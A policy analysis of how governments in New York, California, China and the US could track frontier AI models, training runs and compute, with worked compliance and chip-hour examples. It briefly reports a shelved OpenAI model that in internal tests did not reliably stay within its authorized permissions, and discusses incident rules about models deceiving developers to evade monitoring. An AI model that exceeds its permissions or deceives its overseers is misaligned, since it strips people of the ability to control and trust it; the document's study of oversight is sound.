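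The rule is at least public, so if Elm promises a report for every gain of a certain size and then skips one, outsiders can measure the gain and compare it with the promise. A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework. Fir, with $40 million in revenue, also owes reports on substantially modified versions, but it doesn't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may have no written rule to check its choices against.

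Developers also have some choice in deciding whether they have "deployed" a model. New York defines deploying as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The exception is sensible because a company should be able to send an unfinished model to outside testers without first publishing a report. But a preview for 200 business customers could be a test, a product launch or both, and the developer is the first to decide its "primary purpose". A model that only the developer's own staff use is not deployed, whereas the European Commission treats some internal use as placing a model on the market.

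Under the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines apply only to large developers and cover missing or inadequate documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the framework. Private citizens cannot sue under the law. California's limit is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring a case there too. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes, and in the EU it could face a fine of about $300 million.

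The fines alone are unlikely to change what a very large company does. Publicity and the prospect of an investigation may do more. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

### Risk levels and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Developers also decide how dangerous their models are. The framework must define the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, and it may arrange them in tiers. The upper levels of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are "High" and "Critical". The level OpenAI assigns to a model determines which safeguards the company has promised to have in place.

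In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time OpenAI had launched a model at that level. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking the California law, under which a developer commits a violation if it fails to follow its own framework. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required a model at this level to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model itself deceiving people or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

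OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model had both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out extended work without human direction. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, but it concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53. No court ruling or public finding by California's attorney general appears to have settled the matter.

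OpenAI may well have intended the rule to mean what it says, but it wrote the rule, interpreted it and applied that interpretation to a product it wanted to ship. If an official asked how many of OpenAI's models had needed misalignment safeguards by that date, OpenAI and the Midas Project would give different answers, even though no model was hidden and they agree on the facts of the release.

The dispute was possible because OpenAI had published both the framework and the High rating, so outsiders could compare them. If OpenAI had rated the model slightly below High, the Midas Project would have had much less evidence. Companies that report a high risk level give critics something to check, so a public dispute is a poor guide to which company classifies its models least carefully.

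SB 53 and the RAISE Act both excuse a false statement about risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework, so a court could accept that OpenAI sincerely believed its reading of the framework and still have to decide whether that reading was right.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that never shipped

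In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. A regulator would presumably want to know about such a model. Suppose it took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is likely for a successor to OpenAI's flagship, and that OpenAI gives outsiders access only for testing.

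| Duty | What triggers it | Does it reach GPT-6.1 Astra? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration, in New York only | A large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state | OpenAI has to register anyway, and the statute doesn't require it to list the model |
| Safety framework | Being a large frontier developer | Yes, including security for the unreleased weights |
| Transparency report | Deployment | No |
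| Summary of risk from internal use | An assessment of that risk | Only if OpenAI uses the model internally and assesses the risk |
| Incident report | A critical safety incident | Only if something happens that meets the definition |

When OpenAI shelved the model, only California's law was in force. New York's RAISE Act will cover the model from January 2027, but only if OpenAI developed or operates any part of it in the state. Nobody sells the model, so customers in New York can't bring it under the Act, and OpenAI might have to establish whether any of its New York staff worked on it.

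Summaries of internal-use risk offer the best chance of finding out about unreleased models. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, a large developer sends the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. State guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the quarter ends. A developer can use a different schedule only if DIGIT agrees to it. In California, developers send the summaries to the Office of Emergency Services and can set another reasonable schedule themselves, as long as they notify the office.

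A developer that made no assessment has nothing to summarize. It can't skip every assessment, because its framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and it must follow the framework. But the statute doesn't require a summary to name each model or give the number in use, so a developer could send one summary for "our most capable internal models", and the official reading it wouldn't know whether that meant two or nine. If OpenAI stores the weights of GPT-6.1 Astra and nobody uses them, there may be no internal-use risk to assess, and the summaries may not mention the model.

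The incident rule probably wouldn't help much either, because a developer could have good reasons to shelve a model and still have no incident to report. One kind of critical safety incident is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. A model that exceeds its permissions in a test hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, and if the test was meant to provoke deception, the definition excludes the result. The other kinds of incident involve actual harm.

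New York has a way to notice when developers don't report real incidents, because members of the public can report suspected incidents through the same system. Developers have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. If DIGIT receives a credible public report but none from the developer, it has evidence that the developer may have failed to report the incident. But *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that amends the law, requires DIGIT to review developers' reports and only allows it to review the public's. DIGIT's annual reports, which begin in 2028, will contain anonymized and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Readers won't be able to match the totals to companies, and the totals will leave out public reports that DIGIT didn't review.

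The state's new testing programme is unlikely to find shelved models. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks, with contributions from more than 80 scientists. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act doesn't remove this limit for unreleased models.

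Employees may be the better source for the number of large training runs. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report violations or serious dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the computing cluster may know exactly how many large runs took place but fall outside that group.

### What auditors would check

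Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists a yearly third-party audit among the requirements of the earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, but the rewrite dropped it. The audits under Illinois's SB 315 are annual and concern compliance, so the auditor mainly compares what a developer did with what the law and the developer's own framework required.

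Suppose Elm's framework commits it to test whether each new or substantially modified model can help with biological weapons. Last year Elm tested three models and published a report on each. It also released a fourth as a minor update, without a test or report, and trained a fifth that it shelved. An auditor who works only from the three reports will confirm those tests and find Elm fully compliant. To find the fourth model, the auditor has to look at releases without reports and ask why each one didn't count as a substantial modification. To find the fifth, the auditor needs the computing records or the list of stored weights.

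An auditor working inside the company is far better placed to do this than a state official reading websites, but only if the audit's scope includes it. Even thorough audits would miss a developer that never realized the law applied to it, because it wouldn't have hired an auditor.

In California, the proposals have concerned auditors. AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, provides for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and for the public to report misconduct by those enrolled. This could make audits more trustworthy, since an auditor who approves whatever a client submits would risk a complaint on record. However, an official could use the register to check whether Elm's auditor had enrolled, but not to find out how many models the auditor had examined or how many Elm had trained.

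SB 813, from the same year, proposed voluntary certification of AI models by independent private organizations. Certification might reveal a good deal about the models developers submitted, but developers would have little reason to submit models they had shelved or considered too risky to sell. The number of certified models therefore would not indicate how many others there were.

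## China's filing requirement before public release

A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the public in China generally has to file it with the government first. A company that doesn't file may therefore be unable to offer its product, whereas New York enforces its developer register with a daily fine. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, publishes the number of filings it has accepted. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, and the CAC's local offices had registered another 955 applications that use filed models. The European Commission has published no comparable figure. However, the Chinese totals count products rather than models.

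### Who has to file

The filing requirement comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in China. A company can be a provider even if it offers its model only through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

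Article 17 limits the filing duty to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", which roughly means those that could influence what many people think or get them to act together. The Interim Measures don't define the phrase, so providers have to decide whether their services qualify. A general chatbot almost certainly does, but a tool that designs machine parts might not. A provider in doubt would be wise to file. When the CAC announced an enforcement campaign in April 2026, it stressed that all generative AI services must complete the required procedures, according to HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*.

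The Interim Measures do not apply to organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. *平衡與發展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, explains that the government made this exclusion explicit after public comments on an earlier draft. The exclusion spares developers much of the paperwork during research and reassures companies that want AI only for their own staff. It also lets a developer train a very capable model and use it internally for years without filing anything under these rules.

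### Provincial and national review

Article 17 refers to an older procedure for recommendation algorithms, which gives a provider ten working days after launch to file. For generative AI, the CAC runs an additional and stricter procedure, usually called large-model filing, which the provider has to complete before launch. The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes the steps:

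1. The company gets a filing form from the provincial office of the CAC.
2. It assesses its own service and submits the results, supporting documents and test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and tries again.
4. The national office reviews the documents a second time and carries out its own technical review. If the service passes, it receives a filing number. If it fails, the company has to go through the filing process again.

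The process is called a filing, but a company can fail it at two points, and news reports often call the result an approval. In addition to reporting on itself, the company must supply accounts with and without its additional content filters, so testers can compare the model's own answers with those that users would see. The other documents include the security assessment report, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

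The security assessment covers the training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets requirements for each. One annex lists the main risks in training data and generated content, and another suggests ways to assess them. The Interim Measures ban content that incites subversion of the state, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads harmful falsehoods. They also require providers to prevent discrimination and respect personal data and intellectual property.

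It is unclear how strictly providers follow the standard. 贾's *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* points out that a 2024 technical document on the same subject wasn't binding and that its effect depended on how regulators, companies and outside assessors used it. *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the final standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions whether the government can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

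Each completed filing should involve at least one security assessment, so 1,245 filings give a rough minimum for the number of assessments. The true number is probably much higher, because a service may be tested several times before it passes. The totals also exclude services that failed and never reapplied, which might be the most useful ones for a regulator interested in dangerous models to know about.

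### Products built on a filed model

Many companies sell AI products that run on another company's model. If that company has already filed the model and the product calls it directly, through an API or otherwise, the CAC's local office registers the product instead of requiring a filing. The company selling the product doesn't have to submit a security assessment report, and the product receives a "launch number" rather than a filing number. English-language news reports often use "registered" for both procedures, which makes it easy to compare the wrong totals.

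Ginkgo, Hazel and Ivy are three more invented companies. Ginkgo trains a model and launches a public chatbot in China. Hazel and Ivy build apps that send their users' questions to Ginkgo's model. Ginkgo has also trained two other models separately.

| What exists | Procedure | Filings | Registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginkgo's public chatbot | Filing | 1 | 0 |
| Hazel's homework app | Registration | 0 | 1 |
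| Ivy's travel app | Registration | 0 | 1 |
| A Ginkgo model that only its own staff use | None | 0 | 0 |
| A Ginkgo video service offered only in Brazil | None | 0 | 0 |

The separate category lets an official see one base service and two products that depend on it, instead of counting Ginkgo's chatbot model three times. The official still wouldn't know that Ginkgo has three models. If Hazel trained Ginkgo's model further instead of calling it directly, Hazel would presumably have to file its own service, and the filings would then include two services that share one pre-training run.

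Apps already online must display the name of the filed model or registered service they use, with its filing or launch number, either in a prominent place or on the product page. An outsider could collect these numbers and group the apps by model. Hazel and Ivy can use the easier procedure only if Ginkgo has filed, so they have a reason to check that it has.

The older algorithm filings form a separate list. Han Kun (2023) explains that the rules on "deep synthesis", which cover AI-generated text, images and sound, require filings from companies that offer services and from those that supply the technology. Ginkgo and Hazel could each also be on that list, so adding it to the others could count the same products twice.

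### The totals since 2023

The CAC reported 64 filings by the end of 2023 (Cui, 2025, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*). The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from its annual notices, which MLex summarized in *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In 2026 the CAC has published figures every two months.

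| Period | New filings | Total filings | New registrations | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to end of 2023 | 64 | 64 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 | 105 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 46 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 868 | 49 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
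| September–October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

The table's totals for the first four months of 2026 are the earlier totals plus the new entries in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and its record of the following notice. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) give the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC's) figures for June and August. The latest row is from the CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

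The new entries add up exactly to the published totals, so the CAC has never subtracted anything. The Interim Measures provide for cancelling a filing, and some of the services from 2023 have probably closed. Either no provider has cancelled or the CAC leaves cancelled services in the total. The figure of 1,245 is therefore best read as the number of filings ever completed. Dividing it by the number of services now on offer would overstate coverage and could give a result above 100%.

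An entry also doesn't necessarily correspond to a single model or company. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) makes this point about both totals. A company that already has a public chatbot can gain another entry by launching a phone assistant. The latest filings include three services that run on phones, which etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) lists as Honor's YOYO Claw, Xiaomi's miclaw and an assistant from StepFun.

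Apple's case complicates the count in the other direction, because one named service may involve at least two models. *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026) reports that Apple won approval for its AI service on iPhones in July and on tablets and laptops in November. Apple has trained a language model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support, and Alibaba says the service will also give users access to its Qwen model.

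Model updates are also hard to see. The September–October notice reports 133 new filings but only one change to an existing filing. Since developers update their models often, most updates probably don't change the published filing, so one entry could cover several model versions.

### Models that need no filing

The Interim Measures have no compute threshold. A small company's poetry generator and a leading developer's chatbot each count as one filing if the filing duty applies to them, so nobody can work out from the 1,245 filings how many models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The CAC can ask a provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithms work. Those answers might help the CAC estimate a particular model's training compute, but the public totals don't include them.

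Abandoned training runs and shelved models don't appear in the totals either, so a Chinese counterpart of GPT-6.1 Astra would need no filing.

A service offered only abroad is also outside these rules. A Chinese developer that sells in Europe comes under EU law instead, and some Chinese providers' training-data summaries are missing there. If a foreign developer offers a service in China that breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it, so a foreign model may be absent from the register because people in China can't use it.

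Export controls may eventually provide a second list of models. In October 2026, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*. The government had just proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. If officials compared those registrations with the CAC's filings, they might find models that Chinese companies offer only abroad, but they wouldn't find models that never leave the company.

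### Enforcement against unfiled services

The CAC has been looking for services that should have filed and didn't. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that a national campaign in 2025 included unfiled models among its targets. In the cases it reviewed, local penalties mostly concerned content safety or missing filings and registrations. In Shanghai, officials had 15 large platforms remove unfiled AI products, unauthorized face- and voice-cloning tools and related advertising. By June 2025, platforms there had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules. That figure covers every kind of violation, so it isn't a count of missing filings.

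The campaign that began in April 2026 listed failure to file or register first among the seven targets of its opening phase. In July, Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) carried the CAC's announcement that officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026) calls them all "removed", but the Chinese word is broader and could include products that officials ordered companies to fix. Again, the CAC didn't publish how many were unfiled.

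This missing number makes an enormous difference. At the end of June, the CAC had 988 filings and 598 registrations, or 1,586 entries. Suppose none of the 14,000 products was among them. If every one of those products should have had its own entry, the register covered about 10% of the known total:

1,586 ÷ (1,586 + 14,000) ≈ 10%

If only one in a hundred should have had an entry, coverage was about 92%. Even that estimate could be too high, because it leaves out unfiled services that officials didn't find.

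The CAC could narrow this range considerably by publishing the number of products that officials acted against because they had no filing or registration. Without that number, the best public clue is the rise in new entries after the campaign began. Local offices registered 95 applications in the first four months of 2026 and 425 in the next six, about three times as many per month. New filings per month roughly doubled. Some of the increase must come from companies filing or registering late under pressure, so the earlier totals were missing more products than they appeared to be. But companies were also launching new products, and the totals don't separate those from older products that had been online without an entry.

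The campaign's methods, which can find unfiled chatbots, are more promising than its published numbers. Huawei now checks for filings in its app store, which comes close to a completeness audit but will miss a chatbot that runs only on a website. The Interim Measures let users complain about services that break the rules, and the CAC opened a dedicated channel for reports about AI. Beijing's office combines platforms' own checks with routine patrols, technical screening and tips.

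Local lists offer another check. Shanghai had registered 211 applications by 3 August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026). A summary published by Yicai puts Guangdong's total at only 47 on 20 April, although the province includes the technology centre of Shenzhen. The dates are more than three months apart, and Shanghai may have more of these products, but a gap that large would be a good reason to sample apps from companies in each place and count how many display a valid number.

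## The withdrawn US federal reporting plan and checks against computing records

Under China's filing rules, a developer can train a model of any size without telling the government, as long as it never offers the model to the public. US federal policy took the opposite approach for just under 15 months. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered large training runs whether or not they led to a product, and also required reports from the owners of very large computing clusters. President Donald Trump revoked the order before the permanent reporting system was in place. The design is still relevant to counting training runs because it would have given officials a second list to check developers' reports against.

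### What the order asked of developers

The order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to do so. These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California and New York later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

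Companies had to describe their ongoing and planned training, who owned and held each model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attack. The requirement to report on weights would have helped most with shelved models. If this order had been in force in September 2026, and GPT-6.1 Astra took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, OpenAI would have had to report who held the weights even though it never released the model.

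Companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include "any" they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model copying itself. Read literally, that covers every test on those subjects, including those a developer would rather leave out of a system card. But the developer would still have decided which tests counted as red-teaming.

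### Quarterly notices of planned and current runs

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required US companies to notify BIS every quarter if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months.

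Because each notice covered plans for the next six months, a planned run would usually appear more than once. Juniper, another invented company, plans a run for September. It has to include the run in its notice of 15 April, which covers plans up to 15 October, and again in its notice of 15 July. If the run is missing from the October notice, BIS can ask whether Juniper cancelled it, finished it or forgot to report it. Officials would also have to recognize the April and July entries as the same run, or they would count it twice.

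A company would have notified BIS by email. BIS would then have sent questions about the training, the weights, the test results and other safety matters, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer. BIS could have detected a missing answer because it had asked the question, but the rule gave it no similar way to detect a missing notification.

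Under the withdrawn plan, a company that had filed a notice and had nothing new to report would have had to confirm this every quarter until it had done so seven times in a row. For almost two years, BIS could therefore have told a company with no large runs from one that had stopped filing. A company that had never filed would not have had to confirm anything, so BIS could not have learned anything from its silence.

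The proposal also changed what developers had to count, from the total compute used to train a model, under the order's interim test, to the compute used in a training run. Suppose Juniper pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP is over the threshold, but neither stage is over it alone. BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data. That could mean each stage or both together, so Juniper would have had a reasonable argument for not filing.

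The rule was clearer about arithmetic, and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

BIS expected very few reports. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. It noted that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models then in use. BIS said it wanted the rule partly to learn how many US companies were developing models above the threshold or had the hardware to do so.

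A range that starts at zero is a poor denominator for calculating compliance rates, and a weak estimate from an agency that had already surveyed the industry. BIS may have known more than it could publish, because the law authorizing the survey generally keeps companies' answers confidential.

### Reports from the owners of hardware

The order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. The interim definition covered clusters in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and fast connections between machines. The proposed rule raised the required connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre, so two sites with a fast enough link could count as one cluster.

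A cluster needs about 100,000 chips to reach 10^20 operations per second if each chip has a peak speed of 10^15, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. A reportable training run requires far fewer. The 16,384 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B have a combined peak of only about a sixth of the cluster threshold, but at the speed Meta reported, they would reach 10^26 operations in about 177 days. The list of clusters would therefore have left out hardware large enough for a reportable run, and runs on that hardware would have been known only from the developers' own notices.

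A cluster report also doesn't show who used the cluster. To address part of this problem, the order told the Commerce Department to propose a reporting rule for cloud providers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security did in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The order specified that a US provider would report any foreign customer who used its service to train a large model with capabilities that could help in cyberattacks. The report would give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers would have to pass on the same information.

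| Report | Who files it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly notice | The developer | Runs above 10^26 FLOP, current or planned | Runs the developer overlooks or considers exempt |
| Cluster report | The owner of the hardware | Location and maximum speed | Who used the cluster, and for what |
| Cloud report | The cloud provider | A foreign customer and its training run | US customers, and developers with their own hardware |

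The cloud report would have been the most independent of the three, because someone other than the developer would have reported the run itself. It would not have covered a US developer renting from a US provider. In that case BIS would have had the developer's notice and the provider's cluster report, and would have had to ask which runs took place on which cluster. If the developer owned its cluster, both reports would have come from the same company. They would still have been useful together, because it is harder for a company to leave out a cluster than a training run.

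The cloud proposal attracted 522 comments by the deadline of 29 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). In one of them, *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown supported the proposed identity checks on customers but advised BIS not to start monitoring AI training until US allies had agreed to matching rules. Otherwise a foreign developer could presumably move its training to another country's provider, and it would no longer appear on the US list.

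In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, Chaudhry (2024) commented on the rule on developers and clusters for the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with extreme risks from technology. He asked BIS to expand the quarterly reports so that they described red-teaming results and safety practices more accurately. He also recommended a chip registry to track large concentrations of hardware, and a confidential way for employees of AI companies to report information. Both measures would have helped BIS find runs and clusters without relying on the companies' own filings.

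### What the government collected before the revocation

BIS did collect some information through a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, models covered by the order. The technology news site MeriTalk describes the survey as a pilot. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) mentions a White House statement from the same month that reporting had begun, which presumably refers to this survey.

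BIS chose which companies to survey, so it could learn about unknown training runs only at companies it already knew about. BIS doesn't appear to have published how many companies received the survey, how many answered, or how many runs they reported.

The rules never advanced beyond proposals. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, still listed the developer rule as a proposal in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024) and the cloud rule as one in March 2025 (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats Executive Order 14110 as evidence that reporting by cloud providers is "operationally feasible". That seems too generous, because the order only told officials to propose a reporting requirement, and no provider ever had to comply with it.

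Sources also disagree about which order revoked Executive Order 14110. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* names Executive Order 14179, but the official record names Executive Order 14148, which Trump signed on 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) contains the text of that order, which lists 14110 among the revoked orders, and a later letter from Trump to the Speaker of the House confirming this. The confusion probably arose because Executive Order 14179, signed on 23 January, directed officials to review actions taken under the revoked order.

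The current federal approach is voluntary. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before other trusted partners receive it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Models qualify based on their cyber capabilities, as measured by a classified benchmarking process. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. The public also couldn't measure those gaps, because outsiders can't see the test that determines which models count.

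### Comparing declared runs with computing capacity

Suppose the federal plan had survived, and Juniper reported one cluster and one training run in the same 90-day quarter. The cluster has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and the run took 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Officials can estimate how much work the cluster did:

Compute performed = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

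At 40% utilization, close to what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, the result is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

After subtracting the declared run, officials have 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP left to explain. Juniper may have used it for experiments, failed runs or answering users' requests. It would also be enough for one more reportable run.

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization.

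| Assumed utilization | Compute performed (FLOP) | Left after the declared run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × 10^26 | 0.3 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 |

At 30% there is no room for another run above the threshold, and at 50% there is room for one almost twice the threshold. An auditor with access to Juniper's records would do better to start with chip-hours, since the total depends only on the number of chips and the length of the quarter. The cluster had 216 million chip-hours available. At 40% utilization, the declared run used about 139 million of them, which leaves 77 million. Juniper might account for the whole quarter like this:

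| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Records that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 139 | Training logs and saved weights |
| Answering users' requests | 45 | Customer bills and network traffic |
| Experiments | 22 | Job schedules and researchers' notes |
| A failed run | 6 | Training logs and any saved weights |
| Repairs and idle time | 4 | Maintenance records and electricity use |

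The auditor doesn't have to confirm every row. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours at 40% utilization. Once customer bills support the 45 million chip-hours for users' requests, the remaining 32 million are too few to hide a whole reportable run, even if every experiment was part of one. This helps because experiments are the hardest use to check. No customer pays for them, so almost all the evidence comes from Juniper.

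The failed run was small, according to the table, but it could still be missing from an earlier notice. If Juniper had planned for the run to exceed 10^26 FLOP, the company should have listed it there as a planned activity.

A balance for one cluster and one quarter can miss a run that continues into the next quarter or uses several clusters, so officials would have to add up the unexplained time across quarters and clusters. They also couldn't convert that total directly into a number of missing runs, since 10^26 FLOP could be one large run or ten smaller ones that are each below the threshold.

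### How much compute normally goes elsewhere

Juniper's declared run used nearly two-thirds of its chip-hours. At a real developer the share may be much lower. Epoch AI estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development and $2 billion on serving users. Only a minority of the research and development money paid for the final training runs of models OpenAI released.

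Even if those final runs had taken almost half of the $5 billion, they would have cost less than $2.5 billion, leaving at least 64% of the total for other things. A regulator that treated a large remainder as evidence of a hidden run would therefore have suspected OpenAI of hiding most of its work, even though experiments and ordinary customer traffic could explain the remainder.

The same estimate suggests that a large undeclared run could go unnoticed among legitimate experiments unless the auditor sees how the company divided its computing time. Epoch AI's categories wouldn't separate reportable runs from experiments, because the research spending outside the final runs also covers models that OpenAI never released, and a training run for one of those could have been reportable under the federal plan if it was large enough. The estimate also covers a whole company's spending over a year,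 so the split on a single cluster could be quite different during the months of a large training run.

### Methods of checking and how ready they are

Auditors can check a company's account only if its records are reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 proposed methods for monitoring computing hardware, verifying claims about it or enforcing limits. The author based the ratings on published work, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed, rather than on tests of the methods. These seven bear most directly on missing training runs:

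| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chips used and for how long | Usable now | No coverage of developers' own clusters |
| Software that classifies jobs | Whether a job looks like AI training | Usable now if customers cooperate | No systematic tests against deliberate evasion |
| Electricity monitoring | Whether a site is doing heavy computing | Usable now for rough detection | Other scientific computing can look similar |
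| On-site inspection | Whether the hardware matches the declaration | Usable now | Takes many staff and isn't continuous |
| Chip registry | Who has advanced chips | Near-term | Needs tracking throughout a chip's life |
| Operation counters on chips | How much work each chip did | Needs research | No working prototype built for this purpose |
| Proof of training | Whether a chip's work belongs to a declared run | Needs research | No provably secure and efficient version yet |

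Software that classifies computing jobs can be accurate and still mostly flag jobs that aren't AI training. In one set of tests, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Suppose a cloud provider runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time for both kinds. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. Only about one flagged job in six would be training, and an auditor would still have to work out how large each of those runs was.

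Counters on the chips would give a better total. The H100 already has some, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and other software can reach them. Researchers cited in the taxonomy estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop purpose-built versions, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work started in 2026, counters would be widespread in the early 2030s, though companies would still own many older chips without them.

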